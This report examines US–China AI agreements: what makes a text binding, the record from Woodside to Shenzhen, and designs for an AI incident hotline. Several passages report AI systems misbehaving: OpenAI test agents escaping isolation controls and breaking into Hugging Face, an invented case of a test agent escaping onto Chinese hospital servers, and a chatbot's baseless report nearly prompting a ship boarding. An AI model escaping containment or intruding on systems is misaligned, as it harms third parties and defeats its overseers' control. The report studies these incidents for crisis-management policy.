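# Bilateral AI agreements between the United States and China: forms, legal authority and prospects

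## What counts as an agreement between governments, and why do these two discuss one on AI?

A bilateral AI agreement between the United States and China would be a set of promises between the two governments about how they build, test or use artificial intelligence. They could promise something modest, such as warning the other side when an AI system causes a serious accident, or something far-reaching, such as limiting the most powerful systems. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since 2023 and held their first formal dialogue in Geneva in 2024, under President Joe Biden. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping announced a new dialogue, the US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is the White House's term for AI.

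Officials and newspapers use the word "agreed" for most outcomes of meetings between leaders. Two leaders can agree in conversation, in a pair of press releases or in a signed text, and these forms differ greatly in legal weight.

### Binding agreements and political commitments

An agreement is legally binding if the parties intend international law to govern it, whatever title they give it. A state that breaks a binding agreement commits a legal wrong against the other. A political commitment is a promise between governments without that legal force. A government that breaks one breaches no legal duty, but it may lose trust, and the other side may stop keeping its own commitments.

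Governments often prefer non-binding agreements. In 2025 the United States told the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that studies and drafts international law, that such texts offer flexibility with few procedural requirements where legal rights and duties are unnecessary (Congressional Research Service, *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, 2026). Non-binding texts can still matter. The Final Act of the Helsinki Conference was only a political commitment, but it shaped relations between the Western and Soviet blocs from 1975.

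The two forms differ in intent. US officials apply a test from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), which federal agencies follow when they report agreements to Congress. Under that test, the parties must be states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations, and they must intend their undertaking to be legally binding under international law. The matter must be significant, and there must be at least two parties, so a president's unilateral promise of money to earthquake victims abroad does not qualify, even if it is important. The wording must also be specific enough to judge whether a party has met its obligations. The regulation gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of language too vague to bind. But general wording can still bind if the parties intend it to,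 as some very general articles of the United Nations Charter do.

Signatures and final clauses count only as evidence under this test. An oral arrangement can be a binding agreement if it meets the other criteria, and the agency that made it must then put it in writing.

Lawyers judge whether governments intend an agreement to be legally binding largely from its wording. Suppose Washington and Beijing signed a text containing this invented sentence: "Each government intends to notify the other within 24 hours of confirming a serious AI incident." That would be a political commitment, and a government that stayed silent for a week would depart from its plan without breaching international law. If the sentence said "shall notify" instead of "intends to notify", each government would owe the other a notice, and missing the deadline would breach international law. The verb is only evidence of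 intent, however, and a line stating that the text creates no legal obligations would be strong evidence that the governments did not mean to be bound.

In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, which dates from 2008 or earlier, the US State Department advises negotiators to use "should", "intend to" or "expect to" in a text that is not meant to be binding, and to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake". The signatories should be called "participants" rather than "parties", and the text should "come into operation" rather than "enter into force". The department also advises leaving out "will", which sounds like a statement of plans but may still carry a legal commitment for the United States.

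A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. The United States has signed memoranda of understanding that it regards as binding and others that it does not. In September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said that the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Readers cannot tell from the title alone whether that memorandum will be binding.

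International lawyers are still working on a common definition of a non-binding agreement. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented a draft to the International Law Commission in June. It describes a written agreement, between states or international organisations, that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or have other binding effects under international law. The drafters also used the word "participants" to distinguish the text from the law of treaties. They left for later commentary the problem of a document that one side considers non-binding and the other does not, which could easily arise between Washington and Beijing. The State Department's guidance acknowledges that other countries' practice may differ from the American conventions about verbs. It advises negotiators to confirm, before they finish, that they understand the text in the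 same way.

### Two meanings of "treaty"

In international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states. US constitutional law uses the word much more narrowly. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, explains that a treaty in this sense is an international agreement that the President has ratified after two thirds of the Senate consented. The President ratifies the treaty, although people often say that the Senate does. The name "Article II treaty", after the part of the Constitution that lays down this procedure, distinguishes the narrower meaning from the international one.

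The double meaning of "treaty" causes confusion in debates about China. Only Article II treaties need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, so a prediction that the Senate would never accept an AI treaty with Beijing may well be right without ruling out other binding agreements. The United States also makes binding agreements under ordinary laws passed by both houses of Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* describes, and others on the President's constitutional authority alone. International law would treat any of these as a treaty.

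### Fact sheets, readouts and joint statements

Most of the evidence about what Trump and Xi have agreed on AI comes from documents that are not agreements. A joint statement is a single text that both governments have approved, and it is usually a political commitment. A readout is one government's account of a meeting, and a fact sheet is one government's list of results, usually with the favourable ones first. Each government writes its readouts and fact sheets for its own public.

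The two governments can differ widely even when they use the same words. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* compares their accounts of the May 2026 summit, which both used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House attached the phrase to a package of trade deals and new consultative boards, while the Chinese side took it to include respect for China's "core interests" and limits on competition. According to the Chinese readout, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, but the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. The fact sheet listed rare earths, the metals on which China had imposed export controls, but China's main readout did not name them.

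Separate documents can also be good evidence of an agreement if they match. After the September summit the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own text a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the two passages on AI, which are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American version has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI", and it puts the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". The two sides almost certainly settled the wording beforehand, so there is little doubt that both governments accepted the plan. Both passages use "agreed", one of the verbs that the State Department tells its negotiators to avoid in non-binding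 texts, but they read like a political commitment rather than a legally binding one because they do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

The two governments' accounts differ even on what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If they did, Beijing has not adopted the term. The State Council's text used only "AI". When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the official Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by Yang and Wang (2026), used "super intelligence" when summarising Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" when summarising Xi's.

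A more important example comes from the same Shenzhen meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had travelled with Trump, told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese readout contains no such pledge. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, with no mention of armed forces.

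Xi may have said more in the room than the readout records. Governments leave out things they consider minor or would rather not advertise, so the omission is not a denial. But when only one government reports a commitment, the other has made no public statement it can be held to. Bessent's account was also inconsistent about scope, referring first to "any" military decision and then to "major" military actions, which would leave out most of what an army does in a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. Under the American test, the arrangement is far too unspecific to be a binding agreement, and Bessent's account is weak evidence of a political commitment until Beijing repeats it.

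### Frontier models, compute and export controls

Three technical and legal ideas come up in nearly every proposal for a US–China agreement.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarise a contract or help plan an experiment, so people find both useful and dangerous applications that its developer did not have in mind. The most capable models change within months, so an agreement that named particular models would soon be out of date.

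Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, which specialists usually measure in chips or arithmetic operations. Frontier models need enormous amounts of it, supplied by data centres full of specialised chips. Anyone who obtains a model's files can easily copy them, but chips are physical goods, so a government can count them, tax them or block their sale. This is why much of the debate about limiting AI is about chips.

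Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. The United States uses them to keep Chinese buyers from getting its most advanced AI chips. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026 was the H200, a second-tier product of the American firm Nvidia. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again that same week to cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. Washington imposes these controls by itself and can change them without an agreement, but they come up in the negotiations because Beijing wants them removed.

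### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The Geneva talks of 2024 achieved little, partly because of export controls. Singer (2026) recalls in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the chip restrictions lifted.

Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in May 2026 that the situation had changed, first because frontier models could now find serious flaws in software. Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from its rival OpenAI, had found security flaws that human experts had overlooked for decades. Intruders can use such flaws to break in if they learn of them before the software's owner repairs them. Bessent had warned that attackers might use AI against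 American banks on a large scale. Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon, which would expose each country to misuse of the other's models as well as its own.

The second change Singer described was in China, where Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, had built its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the lab's results resembled his company's. This is suggestive, but one laboratory's testing does not establish what the Chinese leadership thinks. Singer also convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, so he starts with some faith in dialogue. But he rejects any trade of "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety promises.

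Then, in July, AI systems themselves did the damage. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of its agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Mythos raised the prospect of people misusing a capable model, and the July break-in added the prospect of agents attacking an outside company during a test. Had the victim been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing could have seen an intrusion coming from American computers and had no quick way to learn that it was an accident. Avoiding that kind of confusion fits the purpose Bessent gave for the new dialogue shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported him saying that the two countries would go on competing and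 had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. He expected them to share methods of testing models and to set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents.

It is harder to say how far these events caused the talks. Both involved American systems, and neither government mentioned them in the sentences announcing the dialogue. Bessent also drew a second lesson from the danger, which is in tension with the first. He told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using, was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

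In early December 2026 the two governments had a dialogue on AI, a plan for an incident channel and some overlapping statements about human control. All of these look like political commitments, and the governments had apparently signed no binding agreement on AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

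## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

The record begins on 15 November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between their governments. The Chinese account listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the meeting's results. The two accounts were compatible and together amounted to a political commitment to talk. Press reports before the meeting had predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but neither account contained one.

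### Why the Geneva talks failed

The two governments took six months to arrange the talks, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

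In Singer's account, the American technical experts wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese diplomats wanted the chip restrictions lifted. American officials had told reporters beforehand that those restrictions were not open to negotiation, so the American delegation had no mandate to discuss the subject Beijing cared about most. The Chinese diplomats were poorly placed to answer the Americans' questions about extreme risks.

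The two delegations differed a little less sharply than this suggests. China's also included officials from the ministries for science and industry and from the internet regulator, and the two Americans in charge were policy officials themselves. The delegations differed in who led them and what they wanted from the talks. Both sides' later accounts fit this reading. The Chinese said they had stated a stern position on American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, and the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The governments issued no joint text and set no date for another meeting. Officials spoke that August of a second round, but none took place before Biden left office.

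The United States and China cooperated better at the United Nations in 2024. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity in July. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and neither text dealt with chips or military AI. They show that each government could support the other's general language when it did not affect any disputed issue.

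### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" at their last meeting as presidents, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include this commitment, along with a statement that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, after carefully considering the risks.

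The Lima statement is the two governments' clearest joint statement on AI and weapons because it specifies that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is only a political commitment, and its sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, although the surrounding sentences do. It is also narrow, covering the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not what leads up to it, such as the early-warning systems that alert a president to incoming missiles. A human could therefore order a nuclear strike because of a false warning from an AI system without either government breaking the commitment.

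The Lima promise also required little new of the United States. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review had already committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is broader than the Lima wording because it also covers actions that inform the decision. China had published no policy of comparable detail, so the United States probably learned more from the statement than China did. Neither side announced a way to verify compliance, and no talks on implementation followed.

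### Was there a signed pact in Beijing?

Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and met Xi in South Korea that October. China's account of the meeting listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the fields where the two countries could cooperate. The meeting produced no agreement on AI.

The next opportunity was Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the first by an American president since 2017. The official texts do not support later reports by some news aggregators that the two presidents signed an AI safety pact there. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with the formula about "strategic stability" and an invitation to Xi to visit Washington in the autumn.

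Officials' later statements are stronger evidence that there was no pact, because much of what they said would make no sense if one existed. On 7 September, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to confirm that AI talks would take place within weeks. According to Phoenix TV, the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in communication on AI. If the governments had signed a safety pact, she could have cited it. Later that month, both governments presented a dialogue "to exchange views" as a new achievement, which would be an odd step down from a pact signed four months earlier. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit also ended without a formal AI agreement.

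The United States and China almost certainly did not sign an AI pact in May 2026. The presidents may well have talked about AI in Beijing, and an aggregator could easily have misreported such a conversation, or a proposal circulating before the summit, as a signed agreement.

### The trade negotiators take over

Treasury Secretary Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng for eight hours on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a commentary by Wang Zhiyuan on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The meeting was the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which also covered tariffs and a planned trade council.

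AI was now on the trade negotiators' agenda. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the exchange the next day. On 24 September, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong called it the "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, but diplomats led those talks. The ministry also said that follow-up work would stay within the trade mechanism.

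This was a change from 2024. Bessent and He Lifeng speak to their presidents directly, and they run the economic relationship, so they can deliver more than a department head at the Foreign Ministry could. Although trade officials were in charge, Greer had said plainly that export controls on chips, which had dominated the earlier talks, were not on the agenda. On 8 September, three American agencies had also accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. Beijing responded to the accusation but still attended the talks. In Geneva, the two sides had been unable to get past a dispute of that sort.

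Beijing's reasons are less clear. Wang connects the talks to a near miss at sea. On 18 September CNN reported that an intelligence analyst with US special operations forces had used an AI chatbot that spring, during the conflict with Iran, to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and concluded that it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

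Wang notes that the story appeared on 18 September, the talks took place on the 20th and the outcome was published on the 26th. Huxiu's commentary concedes that neither government has linked these events. The sequence is also weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because AFP was already asking about imminent AI talks on 7 September, before the story appeared. American officials may have had the incident in mind all along, since they knew of it months before the public did, but there is no evidence that they told Beijing.

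### What the Washington summit created

Xi's state visit followed within days. American officials made their main announcement, a plan for an incident line on AI risk, before the two presidents met, as Kelly and colleagues recount. The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday, 25 September. The Chinese text appeared the next day as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which dates the visit from 23 to 25 September.

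AI is the seventh of the eight Chinese items, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reproduces the American version of the AI item. Both versions are three sentences long and match almost clause by clause.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
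| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

In the first row, the American text describes the SI Dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese text says the two sides agree that it should exist. The difference matters little, though the American wording suits a White House list of achievements. Both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, so both governments apparently counted the New York talks of 20 September as the first.

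The incident channel is further behind. Both governments say they have agreed to create it, but neither claims to have done so. The texts do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or name the office that would answer a call. The Chinese wording, repeated in a state media commentary that the Beijing news site Qianlong carried on 1 October, uses the term *shijian*. This word covers events in general as well as mishaps, so it could include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Wang's commentary described the channel as still a concept in late September and identified the hardest point as the power of definition, meaning who decides that an incident is serious enough to report.

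The Board of Trade, another result of the summit, had already begun managing selected trade issues that week, according to the White House fact sheet cited by CBS News. The planned military memorandum on crisis communication was still to come, "as soon as possible". Xinhua put it in a closing paragraph, outside the eight items, and did not mention AI there. Yet if an AI system misread a cargo ship again, officers would probably need the military line at least as much as a channel for AI incidents.

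The AI items are political commitments, despite the Chinese title, "deliverables and understandings". The governments announced no signature, and the list does not separate the deliverables from the understandings.

On 28 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the intergovernmental AI dialogue and other frameworks. Guo described this as part of building a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's Japanese service. In the same answer Guo called for the United Nations to keep the central role in governing AI. China evidently does not intend the bilateral dialogue to replace multilateral talks, where it has more allies.

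### Did the dialogue meet in November?

The September texts set only one firm date, November, for a session of the SI Dialogue. Whether that session took place is a simple test of whether the two governments were carrying out what they had announced. Neither government appears to have reported a session by early December.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised the dialogue would meet "by November", which could mean before the month began or before it ended. The Chinese text does not have this ambiguity, and Huxiu's commentary also gave a place, Shenzhen, where the leaders of the Pacific economies were to gather that month.

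Officials became less specific as the date approached. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would take part. Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service. Her answer may have been evasive, but it would also be expected if the Foreign Ministry, which had run the Geneva talks, was not running this dialogue.

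Treasury Secretary Bessent discussed the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report in Russian state media dated 11 November, quoted him as saying that the two sides had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". Despite the headline, he did not announce a meeting. By his account, the two countries were still setting up the direct channel for incidents more than six weeks after agreeing on it.

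Eight days later, nearly everyone needed for a session was in Shenzhen. He Lifeng sat in on the meeting between Trump and Xi, and Bessent had travelled with Trump. They could have discussed AI privately there. The two governments could also decide later that the presidents' own conversation was the "next exchange". Without an announcement of either kind, the dialogue most likely missed its date. A delay of some weeks is common in diplomacy and would not mean that the plan had been abandoned. But the longest earlier gap, after Geneva, also began with officials expecting to hold a second meeting in due course.

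### Shenzhen and the claim about military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed humans must stay in control of military AI. This is the largest claim about AI in the record, and Bessent is its only source. AsiaOne reported that he counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest version of his remarks. After speaking of humans always being involved in military decisions, Bessent said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He added that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

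The structure of the official Chinese account makes the absence of any such pledge more telling. The readout by Yang and Wang summarises what Xi said, then what Trump said, and then sets out in a separate paragraph what the two sides agreed. AI comes up only in the first two parts. The summary of Xi includes a remark about keeping AI under human control, and the summary of Trump lists super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation. The paragraph on what they agreed contains a single concrete item, an action plan for the relationship of "strategic stability". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official English version, also includes the action plan.

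Beijing published a view of Xi's that resembles Bessent's claim, but did not present it as an agreement. Xi may have made the general remark about human control, and Bessent may have taken it as assent to an American proposal about weapons. Or the two presidents may have agreed on military decisions, and the Chinese side preferred to say nothing about its armed forces until officials had worked out the details. The action plan may still address the subject, since Guo had tied the AI dialogue to the same relationship in September. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct, but it gives no reason to treat the understanding as more than a spoken exchange that one participant's minister has described.

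China had also shown that it could publish a commitment of this kind. In Lima it endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons and prudence in military AI, in wording that also appeared in the American text. The Shenzhen readout says less about weapons than China had said two years earlier.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Bessent on Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi in the Chinese readout, November 2026 |
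|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Any military decision that SI makes; no autonomy in "major" actions | All AI |
| What humans must do | Keep control | Be involved | Keep control |
| Who published it | Both governments | An American minister, in an interview | China, as Xi's own remark |

Bessent's version is much broader than Lima's, since it would cover drones, air defence and the choice of targets. Its standard may well be weaker, because a person can take part in a decision without controlling it. If CNN's account of the cargo ship operation is right, an analyst queried the chatbot, commanders believed the report, and crews took off, so humans were involved at every stage and the operation would have met the first half of Bessent's formula. The senior analyst stopped it by checking the evidence, which the word "involved" does not require anyone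 to do.

The second half, on autonomy, requires more, but its scope depends on what counts as a "major" action. Boarding one ship might not qualify, and no one has announced talks between the two militaries to define the term.

The dispute from Geneva over AI chips and export controls also persisted. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that it was unchanged even though the presidents held hands and briefly hugged. Negotiators had made the AI talks possible by keeping chips out of them, but they had not settled the dispute, and Beijing can raise it again at any time.

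### The steps in order

The table gives the wording in brief. None of the steps produced a binding agreement, as far as the public record goes.

| Step | Who led | What the texts contain | Form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi | US: address risks of advanced AI through government talks. China: an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Political commitment in separate readouts | Talks in Geneva six months later |
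| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Chhabra and Center; Yang Tao | US: concern about misuse of AI. China: objection to American restrictions | Meeting without a joint text | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Both: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudence in military AI | Political commitment in matching readouts | No announced talks on carrying it out |
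| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | "Strategic stability"; no sign of the reported AI pact | Separate accounts by each government | AI talks in September |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent and Greer; He Lifeng | China: "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism | Consultation | AI items at the Washington summit |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Both: a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next exchange by or in November, an incident channel | Political commitment in matching texts | No reported session by early December; channel still in preparation in November |
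| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | US (Bessent): humans involved in military decisions, no autonomy in "major" actions. China (Xi): AI always under human control | Spoken understanding, reported by one side | No published text; an action plan for the wider relationship to come |

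## What would an agreement on incidents, warnings and testing contain?

The incident channel and the dialogue that the two governments announced in September would not restrict what AI American and Chinese companies build. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid escalating a conflict by accident. They include no way for either side to verify that the other keeps its promises, and no penalty for breaking them. Governments give up little by accepting such steps. Their value depends on working details, almost none of which Washington and Beijing had published by early December.

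### Which events would trigger a message?

Public accounts differ on which incidents would trigger a notice. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two sides discussed notices of AI incidents that threaten national security when they met in New York. By November the plan was a channel for serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Only the first wording would cover an attack in which criminals used a French model to shut down a Chinese port.

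The most detailed public definition of an AI incident comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Karson and Koh set out its provisional recommendations in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published after the May summit. They define an incident as a sudden event in which an AI system fails, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, endangering life or property enough to require a large and urgent response. A model that slowly becomes less accurate would not qualify. They would also exclude clearly hostile acts by a state from the channel.

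Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a longer list in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). It includes unexpected behaviour by a frontier model and notices of weaknesses in AI systems, which could come before anyone suffers harm. An American proposal is narrower. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a hotline for major malfunctions, loss of control over an autonomous system and other serious incidents that threaten either country's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

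A broad definition of an incident would require each government to admit embarrassing failures often, and officials would be tempted to stop reporting them. Under a narrow definition, years might pass without a message, and the people on duty might not know how to handle the first one. Karson and Koh choose a narrow definition and add regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the line working.

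### Who would answer, and how fast?

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because governments often break off military contacts during political quarrels. In one version, the State Department would lead for the United States with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models with their developers. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and AI. Karson and Koh wrote this before the trade negotiators took over the AI talks. Neither the US Treasury nor He Lifeng's office has an obvious team of engineers to answer an alert, so the people who negotiate the channel would probably have to let others run it.

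No published design gives a deadline in hours. Karson and Koh object that existing hotlines are too slow. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in that time.

The designs also don't specify a language for messages, although the Moscow–Washington hotline offers a model. Each side sent written messages in its own language, and the recipient translated them. Karson and Koh would add a standard notification form and a shared set of categories. A form with fixed fields would also avoid the ambiguity of the Chinese word for "incident".

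### A worked example: an American agent on Chinese servers

Suppose an American laboratory is testing how well an agent can break into computers. The agent escapes from the isolated test network, reaches the internet and enters servers that a Chinese cloud company runs for several hospitals. The example is invented but closely follows the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models targeted without being told to. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models were running with reduced safeguards when they got round the controls meant to isolate them.

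The laboratory first has to notice what the agent is doing. Its engineers then stop the agent and telephone CAISI. The channel does nothing to make them call, and Karson and Koh concede that both countries still have underdeveloped systems for reporting AI incidents at home. American officials then decide whether the event qualifies, which is easier in this case because hospitals are in danger. If the agent had only copied some passwords, the event might not qualify, because nobody's life would be at risk and no large response would be necessary. The Hugging Face break-in itself might not have qualified.

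Washington's first message should be short. It would list the addresses of the affected machines, say when the agent entered them, and describe the traces that defenders should look for. It would also state that nobody had sent the agent there and that the laboratory had stopped it. The Cyberspace Administration would acknowledge the message, pass the traces to the cloud company and inform the leadership. Early reports of a break-in are often wrong, so a second message some hours later would correct any errors in the first.

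Washington would withhold the model's files and the layout of the test network, which Beijing does not need and the laboratory would refuse to hand over. The decision is harder if the agent got in through a previously unknown software flaw. Chinese defenders would need to know about the flaw, but Chinese intelligence could use it against American computers until the software's maker repaired it. Washington could warn the maker first and give Beijing a temporary way to block the attack, though this would cause some delay. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts about an incident, but the flaw is itself a technical fact, so that limit does not settle whether to share it.

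Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since an intelligence service might claim that an operation gone wrong was an accident. But the service would have little reason to report a break-in before the victim noticed it, or to hand over the traces needed to end it. An early message is therefore much better evidence of an accident than one sent after the Chinese company has found the intruder.

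If the Chinese company finds the agent first, its engineers cannot tell a runaway test from an attack by the US government. This is a weakness in the plan to exclude hostile acts by states, since a victim often takes weeks to find out who was responsible. The channel would need a way for one government to ask about an intrusion without accusing the other.

### Where the designs differ

The main disagreement is over whether to cover military AI. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposes covering both civilian and military systems, on a new line or an existing one. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and US commanders want to tell the Chinese military that the drone's behaviour was unintended. Karson and Koh's civilian channel would be poorly suited to that call.

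In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a September paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with military and non-military subgroups. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. The two governments would use the dialogue to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Xiao would start smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and build from there.

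Ruhl also goes further than the others in what the two sides would report, suggesting clauses that require notice of major AI training runs and of new military systems that use AI. Both sides would give up more by giving such notice than by reporting an accident, because it would reveal a company's or an army's plans when nothing has gone wrong. At the time, American companies had to tell their own government about large training runs under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

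Lucy Luo argues in the Carnegie Endowment's blog Emissary that a hotline should correct the shortcomings of earlier crisis channels and suit the demands of frontier AI.

### Did legal force make earlier channels work?

After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders concluded that ordinary diplomacy was too slow. The Soviet ambassador in Washington had been sending urgent messages by telegraph runner and, as Ruhl recounts, could only hope that the runner would not stop on the way. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963 and used it dozens of times during the Cold War.

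| Arrangement | Legal form | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Binding | A direct text link between the two governments |
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Binding | Rules for warships and aircraft that meet at sea, with yearly reviews |
| US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Binding | Regular meetings on safety at sea |
| US–China military memoranda, 2014 | Not binding | Notice of major military activities; rules of behaviour for encounters |

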